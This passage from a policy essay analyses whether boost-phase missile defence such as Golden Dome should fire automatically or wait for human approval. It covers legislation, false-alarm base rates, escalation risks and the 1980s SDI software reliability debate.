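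The condition about injury may be harder to meet. A missile that loses thrust during its boost phase can drop a live warhead on people far short of its target, and kill vehicles that miss can fall on China or Russia. The Pentagon would have to show that deaths were not reasonably foreseeable. It might argue that few people live or travel under much of the missile's path, but whether that is true would depend on the path. If the argument failed, the defence would have to meet the bill's full requirements, even with very little time to act.

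Even if the exception applied, the HALO Act would still require realistic tests and regular reports to Congress, including an assessment of how well human oversight had worked. The tests "may", but do not have to, examine whether operators have enough time to exercise judgement and can reject a recommendation. Requiring them to do so would be a small change to the bill and would produce evidence missing from the public record of Golden Dome's tests.

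The HALO Act's exception would lift only the bill's own requirements. Section 224 has no exception for urgent cases, so if it remains in force, a boost-phase defence exempted from the HALO Act would still need an affirmative human decision.

### The Geneva talks

International rules could add requirements. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of arms. A group of government experts has worked on the elements of a possible agreement. The United States and Russia have resisted legally binding rules.

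If the experts agree on a text, its definitions will largely determine what the rules mean for boost-phase defence. If they define as autonomous every system that a person can only override, as the HALO Act does, the rules could cover many fast missile defences, including those already in service. If they exempt weapons that attack only objects, orbital interceptors would probably be exempt, because a ballistic missile has no crew. But the software could mistake a crewed space rocket for a missile.

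## What happens if an automatic response is wrong, and what if a human response is late?

An automatic defence could mistakenly destroy a peaceful rocket belonging to a nuclear power, while a person who decides too late could let a nuclear warhead through. Which error is worse depends on how likely an attack is at the time and how likely a mistaken shot is to start a war, and nobody can measure either. But in peacetime most alarms would probably be false, even if the software classified 99 launches in 100 correctly.

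### When is it worth firing?

Call the probability that a launch is an attack P, the cost of shooting at a peaceful rocket C_wrong, and the cost of letting an attack through C_missed. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − P) × C_wrong, because it does harm only if the launch is peaceful. Holding fire has an expected cost of P × C_missed. Firing is therefore the better choice when

P > C_wrong ÷ (C_wrong + C_missed)

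If a wrong shot and a missed attack are equally bad, the defence should fire when an attack is more likely than not. If a missed attack is 99 times as bad, the defence should fire at anything with more than a 1 per cent chance of being an attack.

C_missed is the harm that firing would have prevented, which is less than the loss of a city because the interceptor might miss, or a later layer of defence might stop the warhead anyway. Counting the whole city would make it seem right to fire at almost everything. Suppose a warhead that gets through kills a million people, the interceptor has a 50 per cent chance of success, and later layers stop half of the warheads that reach them. Firing then saves an average of 1,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 250,000 lives.

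Most of C_wrong comes from the risk of war. Losing a satellite launcher costs money but usually kills no one. If one mistaken shot in 10,000 led to a nuclear war that killed 100 million people, however, mistaken shots would kill an average of 10,000 people each. The table uses these invented figures and varies only the risk of war.

| Chance that a wrong shot starts a nuclear war | Average cost of a wrong shot | Fire only if the chance of attack exceeds |
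|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 lives | 0.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 lives | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 lives | 29% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 lives | 80% |

No data exist for choosing between these rows, because no country is publicly known to have shot down another's ICBM or space launcher in flight. Whoever sets the threshold in an automatic system is making a political judgement about how Russia or China would react, even if the software stores it as a single number.

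### How often would an alarm be false?

The astronomer Jonathan McDowell's public launch record, *Satellite statistics* on Jonathan's Space Pages, lists 329 attempts to reach orbit in 2025. The United States made 181 of them, leaving 148 launches by other countries for an American defence to judge. The worldwide total was 25 per cent above the previous record, set in 2024, according to Aviation Week's *Global Orbital Launch Rate Jumped 25% In 2025* (2026).

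If software wrongly labelled 1 per cent of those 148 launches as attacks, it would produce about 1.5 false alarms a year. Now assume that the chance of a real attack is 1 in 100 each year and that the software would recognise 99 per cent of attacks. It would then produce 0.0099 true alarms a year on average, and the chance that any given alarm was real would be

0.0099 ÷ (0.0099 + 1.48) ≈ 0.7 per cent

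There would be about 150 false alarms for every real one, because peaceful launches are far more common than attacks. Even if the software mistakes only a small share of them for attacks, the false alarms outnumber the real ones. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem.

| Peaceful launches labelled as attacks | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5 a year | 0.7% |
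| 0.1% | One every 7 years | 6% |
| 0.01% | One every 68 years | 40% |

Even in the last row, an alarm is more likely to be false than real. If the yearly chance of attack were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100, the chance that an alarm in that row was real would fall to about 6 per cent.

If advance notice let operators clear 95 per cent of foreign launches, the software would have to judge only seven or eight a year. An alarm from software that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless launches would then have a 12 per cent chance of being real. A reliable list of announced launches would therefore reduce false alarms as much as cutting the software's false-alarm rate to one-twentieth, and would probably be much cheaper.

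The calculation leaves out missile tests and other rockets that never reach orbit. Jonathan's Space Pages had counted 239 known suborbital launches in 2026 by late June. Many would be too small to resemble an ICBM, but medium-range missiles can look much like one in the first minute. The calculation also treats every launch as equally likely to be mistaken for an ICBM, but mistakes would be concentrated among new rockets and unfamiliar launch sites, where operators would also be least likely to have advance notice.

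An alarm is more likely to be real in a crisis. Suppose intelligence suggests a 10 per cent chance of attack in the coming week. Other countries launch about three rockets to orbit in a typical week, so software with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would produce about 0.03 false alarms, and any alarm would have a 78 per cent chance of being real. This is a reasonable argument for General Guetlein's plan to automate more of Golden Dome as a threat grows. But a mistaken shot would also be more dangerous in a crisis. If it had a 1 in 100 chance of starting a nuclear war, firing would be justified only if the alarm had at least an 80 per cent chance of being real, which is slightly above the 78 per cent in this example.

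### The price of waiting

If a decision comes too late for a boost-phase intercept, a city may still be saved, because the United States also has interceptors in Alaska and California that attack warheads in midcourse. But there are few of these interceptors, and they have to tell warheads from decoys.

Gopalaswamy and Dant describe a real case in which nobody fired. On 28 January 2024, an attack drone reached Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, while a friendly drone was returning. The attack killed three soldiers and wounded more than 40. A drone is a very different target from an ICBM, but the case shows that hesitating over a confusing track can also kill people.

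The earlier formula can be extended to show when a human check is worth its delay. For a fleet designed to fire at once at a solid-fuelled missile, a 30-second pause creates up to a 41 per cent chance that no interceptor can still arrive. Suppose a person uses the pause to catch a fraction f of the false alarms, and never rejects a real attack. Compared with firing at once, the check saves (1 − P) × f × C_wrong and costs 0.41 × P × C_missed. It is worthwhile if

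f > 0.41 × r

where r is the odds of an attack, P ÷ (1 − P), divided by the odds at which firing becomes the better choice. If the odds are exactly at that threshold, r is 1 and the person has to catch 41 per cent of false alarms. At twice the threshold odds the person has to catch 82 per cent, and above about 2.4 times even a perfect checker would not be worth waiting for. If the odds are below the threshold, the software should hold fire anyway, so the person loses nothing by looking for a reason to shoot.

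A human check is therefore most valuable for doubtful launches. A larger fleet would reduce the 41 per cent, as would firing at once and keeping the option of recall. Either measure would make a check worthwhile in more cases.

### Who gets hurt

The worst direct result of firing at the wrong rocket would be the death of a crew. *2026 Rocket Launch Recap* counts 17 people launched into space in roughly the first five months of 2026. Crewed launches should be among the easiest to clear in advance, because governments announce them and use only a few launch sites. If one were hit, the most likely cause would be an error in the list of announced launches or software that failed to check it.

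An uncrewed rocket could still carry an expensive satellite, whose owner would probably regard the interception as an attack. The United States argues that military activity in space is lawful if it respects the United Nations Charter, which prohibits the threat or use of force. As Just Security's *America's Missile Shield Raises Legal and Cybersecurity Concerns* explains, this position allows a state to use orbital interceptors in proportionate self-defence. Destroying a weather satellite would be hard to describe as proportionate self-defence.

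Shooting down another state's test missile may be even more dangerous. Russia and China test missiles partly to show that their nuclear forces work. If an American interceptor destroyed one, that country's leaders would have to consider whether it was a mistake or the start of an attempt to disarm them. They might also learn of the interception from sensors before anyone in Washington could call.

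Even a correct shot can harm people in another country, because the warhead and fragments of the missile come down short of the target. Barton and colleagues assumed that the warhead might survive, because it is only loosely coupled to the missile and is built to withstand re-entry. The warhead and fragments would land outside the attacking country, possibly in a country friendly to the United States or in the United States itself.

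If an interceptor disables the booster but leaves the warhead intact, the defence has very little control over where the warhead lands. By Wright's figures, each second near the end of the burn moves the impact point by about 500 kilometres, so a two-second error in timing could move it from empty tundra to a city. How long a missile takes to lose thrust after a hit is also uncertain. Barton and colleagues knew of no adequate way to control where the warheads would land. Destroying the warhead would solve the problem, but they thought this much harder than disabling the booster.

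A late human decision could therefore change who is in danger even if the interceptor hits. On a path from North Korea to the eastern United States, an early hit might drop the warhead on China or Russia, and a later one might drop it on Canada. No test has measured this risk, but it follows from well-understood physics. The risk also reduces the benefit of firing for any defender that values lives outside its own borders.

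### Is automatic defence less dangerous than automatic retaliation?

Supporters of automation reply that interceptors are less dangerous than nuclear missiles. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), the report of the Strategic Defense Initiative's panel on computing for battle management, noted that none of the proposed space-based weapons could cause damage at the Earth's surface. It suggested that a purely defensive force might need less human control than an offensive one. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989) put the case more strongly, arguing that orbital interceptors accidentally fired towards the Earth would burn up in the atmosphere because they have no heat shields, and that the Brilliant Pebbles interceptors carried no explosives.

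When no rocket has been launched, a mistaken automatic interception would do less harm than a mistaken automatic retaliation. If NORAD's 1979 false alarm of 1,400 missiles had triggered an automatic retaliation, millions of people might have died. If it had triggered orbital interceptors, they would have flown towards empty points in space and burned up. The United States would have lost expensive hardware and part of its defence for a time, but it would have killed nobody directly.

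The reply is a much weaker excuse when the mistake involves a real rocket. All the false alarms in the calculation above involve real rockets, and an interceptor without explosives would still destroy a rocket by hitting it.

It also applies less well to interceptors on ships or land. Barton and colleagues warned that any interceptor with a speed of five kilometres per second or more could look like an attack. Fired at a North Korean missile, such an interceptor would generally fly north-west across China towards Russia, and the faster models they considered would have the range of an ICBM. Like the American defence, an officer in Moscow or Beijing would then see a large rocket approaching and have little time to identify it. Automatic defence would directly destroy far less than automatic retaliation, but it might still provoke another country to retaliate.

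### Deception and intrusion

An adversary might try to cause either error. Barton and colleagues listed rocket-propelled decoys, jammers and several nearly simultaneous launches among the effective countermeasures to boost-phase interceptors. A decoy that burns like an ICBM could draw interceptors out of orbit before the real attack, and each pair of interceptors would cost the defender $44 million, based on CBO's figures.

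Experience in the Red Sea partly supports this concern. According to Gopalaswamy and Dant, American warships there shot down hundreds of Houthi drones with interceptors that cost a hundred times as much as the drones. A rocket that could be mistaken for an ICBM would cost much more than a drone, so the defender's cost disadvantage would be smaller. Nobody has tried the tactic against a boost-phase defence.

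A person might not recognise the first decoy, but could start to suspect a trick after the second or third. Software could also limit how many interceptors it fired at doubtful targets, but an adversary who discovered the limit could use decoys to reach it and then attack.

A cyberattack could stop the defence from firing, or make it fire at a peaceful launch. Just Security reports that the Missile Defense Agency failed several cybersecurity audits in 2018 for problems including poor password practices and a lack of encryption. The audits are evidence of weakness, but they are eight years old and do not show that an intruder could have reached the fire-control software. Human approval would help only if the officer could see data that the intruder had not altered.

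### Weapons near other countries' satellites

Orbital interceptors can also attack satellites, which are easier targets than missiles because they follow predictable paths and have no burnout deadline. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) concluded that most missile-defence weapons would be useful against satellites before they were good enough to stop missiles. In 2008 a US Navy ship destroyed a failing American satellite with a modified missile-defence interceptor, which is direct evidence that interceptors launched from the surface can attack satellites.

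Other governments therefore have reason to see a large constellation of interceptors as a threat to their satellites. American officials have also become more open about such weapons. According to Gopalaswamy and Dant, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said in September 2026 that the United States already had space control weapons in orbit.

The danger could grow if two countries had orbital defences. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that this might strongly reward whichever side attacked the other's defences first. It found that neither the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, which ran the programme, nor its contractors had seriously studied the situation. The published report included the conclusions, but the Pentagon withheld the chapters analysing attacks on the defence.

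Automation would leave less time to correct a mistake. For example, American software might fire at a Chinese satellite launcher, sending interceptors near several Chinese satellites. Chinese software then attacks the nearest interceptors. The American software detects an attack on its constellation, which it is programmed to treat as a sign of war, and begins to fire at every Chinese launch. All this could happen in a few minutes with each system working as its designers intended.

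No such exchange has occurred, and only one of the two sides in this example is known to be planning a boost-phase defence, so the danger is hypothetical. The scenario is plausible because each step requires only a rule that a cautious military might adopt, but nobody can reliably estimate how likely it is.

A slower kind of escalation is also possible. In *Missile Defense Reimagined*, Deaile applies the ideas of three Cold War deterrence theorists to Golden Dome. Deaile concludes that the system could offer limited protection against small nuclear states, but could weaken deterrence between the United States and its main rivals unless Washington showed restraint. The United States has kept its current interceptor force small, and made its size public, partly to avoid threatening Russia's or China's ability to retaliate. If either country came to doubt that ability, it might build more missiles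 or prepare to launch them sooner. This argument is also theoretical, though both governments have condemned Golden Dome as an invitation to an arms race in space.

### The software dispute of 1985 to 1988

Besides making classification errors, the software might fail altogether. Computer scientists argued about this risk after David Parnas resigned from the Strategic Defense Initiative's computing panel on 28 June 1985. Parnas had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years and did not object to defence research in general.

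Parnas submitted eight short essays with his resignation, later published together as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). He began with the difference between software and other engineering. A slightly heavier load on a bridge causes a slightly larger bend, so engineers can test a few loads and calculate the rest. A program has an enormous number of separate states, and a tiny change in its input can send it into one that nobody has examined. Computer chips also have many states, but engineers build them from repeated small circuits that they can test fully, while software has no such repetition.

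Parnas argues that programs become reliable because people use them and correct the errors that appear. For example, the armed forces flew programmers to ships by helicopter to repair software, and programmers left debugging notes on the walls of computer trucks in Vietnam. But nobody could test a missile defence under realistic conditions, and its only battle would be over before anyone could correct a fault. It would also have to meet strict deadlines while an enemy was destroying parts of it, and its designers would have to make assumptions about enemy weapons, which the enemy could change on the day of the attack.

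Parnas did not expect new methods to solve the project's problems. The artificial intelligence of the time often relied on rules of thumb collected from human experts. Programmers added a rule whenever they found a case the program could not handle, which made the program hard to understand or predict. For some tasks, such as telling warheads from decoys in flight, there might be no human experts to copy. Mathematical proof worked only for programs of well under 500 lines. More fundamentally, a proof shows that a program meets its specification, and nobody knew enough about a future attack to write a trustworthy specification.

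John McCarthy, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, disagreed. His July 1985 draft, *Computing for SDI*, argued that no law of computer science makes it impossible to verify even the most complex programs. This answers a claim that such software is impossible in principle, but Parnas's main claim was the narrower one that nobody could justify confidence in this software before its first use.

The remaining panel members published their answer in December as the Eastport Study Group. They concluded that suitable software was possible within several years, but they also agreed with parts of Parnas's criticism. They called battle management the most important problem in strategic defence, and they criticised contractors for designing the sensors and weapons first and treating the software as an addition worth less than 5 per cent of the cost.

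To simplify the software, the panel proposed that small groups of satellites track and attack targets mostly by themselves, with a central authority giving only general orders. Close coordination, for example to stop two interceptors from attacking the same missile, would improve performance by only about 20 per cent, which the panel thought too little to justify the extra complexity.

Independent groups would also be easier to test. The panel accepted that a full-scale test was impossible without a war, but pointed out that the same was true of the US nuclear force. If a type of missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners expect about 80 per cent of those missiles to work, because one missile's failure does not usually cause another's. The panel hoped to judge a defence in the same way, by testing its parts.

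This was a good answer to the fear that one error would bring down the whole system, but it is weaker against errors that all the parts share. If 1,000 interceptors each have an independent 20 per cent chance of failure, about 800 will work. If there is instead a 20 per cent chance that every copy of the software has the same hidden fault, the average is still 800, but one time in five none will work. A shared fault in classification could also make every satellite within range attack the same peaceful rocket.

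Decentralisation also makes human control harder. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *Report to Congress on the Strategic Defense System Architecture* (January 1988) described a network of battle managers, with one on every satellite or other platform, and promised "positive man-in-the-loop" control from centres in the United States. Independent satellites can keep fighting if their links to the ground fail, but people can no longer control them.

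The Office of Technology Assessment reported four months later. Its advisory panel included Parnas and Charles Seitz, who did much of the work on the Eastport report. The office found a "significant probability" of catastrophic failure the first time the defence was used in a real war. It defined catastrophic failure as a drop of at least 90 per cent in performance. It also found no adequate model for developing such software. The United States had experience only with terminal defences, and other large systems, such as telephone networks and the Navy's Aegis, were too different to serve as models.

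Officials at the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization replied that the problems were manageable and that the armed forces had deployed both Aegis and the Minuteman missile without complete testing. The Heritage Foundation accused critics of a double standard, arguing that nobody had tested a full nuclear attack either. It also cited estimates that battle management would need four to six million lines of code, compared with about 16 million for Aegis. But the number of lines is a poor guide to reliability, because even a short program can be hard to trust if nobody knows what conditions it will meet.

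Newspapers overstated the finding. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work* reported that the system "likely" would fail. The Heritage Foundation rightly objected that a significant probability of failure need not mean that failure is likely. The Office of Technology Assessment had explained "significant probability" as one "large enough to take seriously", which could be well below 50 per cent.

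### What testing and AI change

Missile defences have since been used in combat. According to Deaile, Israel and its partners stopped nearly 99 per cent of about 320 drones and missiles that Iran launched on 13 April 2024. This is strong evidence that complex defence software can work during a large attack. But Israel had years of practice, and Deaile reports that the interception rate fell to 90 per cent or lower when Iran later used more advanced weapons. Both facts fit Parnas's argument that software becomes reliable through use and may perform worse when the enemy's attacks change. None of these defences attacked missiles during their boost phase.

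Engineers can now test a boost-phase defence's classification software under real conditions by connecting it to live satellite data, with the weapons disconnected, and recording what it would have done at every launch. This would measure the rate of false alarms, though slowly. If the software makes no mistakes in n launches, its error rate is below about 3 ÷ n, with 95 per cent confidence. A year of 148 foreign launches without a mistake would show only that the rate was below about 2 per cent. Showing that it was below 0.1 per cent would take about 20 years at the 2025 launch rate. Even a perfect record over all 7,390 orbital attempts in history would show only that it was below about 0.04 per cent.

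Every major change to the software would weaken the earlier evidence, because the new version might make different mistakes. Testing each version on the same recorded launches would help, but engineers would have to keep some recordings out of the software's training. Otherwise, it might do well only on launches it was trained on.

The same method cannot measure missed attacks, so engineers still depend on simulation to estimate them. Computers can now run far more simulated battles than in 1985, and AI can search for the combinations of timing, damage and deception that are most likely to defeat the defence. The results still depend on assumptions about the enemy's missiles. Gopalaswamy and Dant could find no Golden Dome contract for a model to rehearse the rule that connects sensors to weapons, or for a test to prove that the rule works.

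AI has weakened Parnas's argument about programming much more than his argument about specifications. It can write and check code quickly, and it can help produce machine-checked proofs for programs far longer than 500 lines. Such a proof could show that the software never fires without an officer's approval, or never fires at a launch on the cleared list. These are precise rules, and proving that software follows them would improve on anything available in 1985.

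No proof could establish that the software fires only at attacks, because whether a launch is an attack depends on what the people who launched the rocket intend. A machine-learning classifier does not need hand-written rules, but its designers may be unable to predict when it will fail, which is the weakness Parnas disliked in the older programs. It might classify every launch correctly for ten years and then misclassify a new rocket on an unannounced flight during a crisis.
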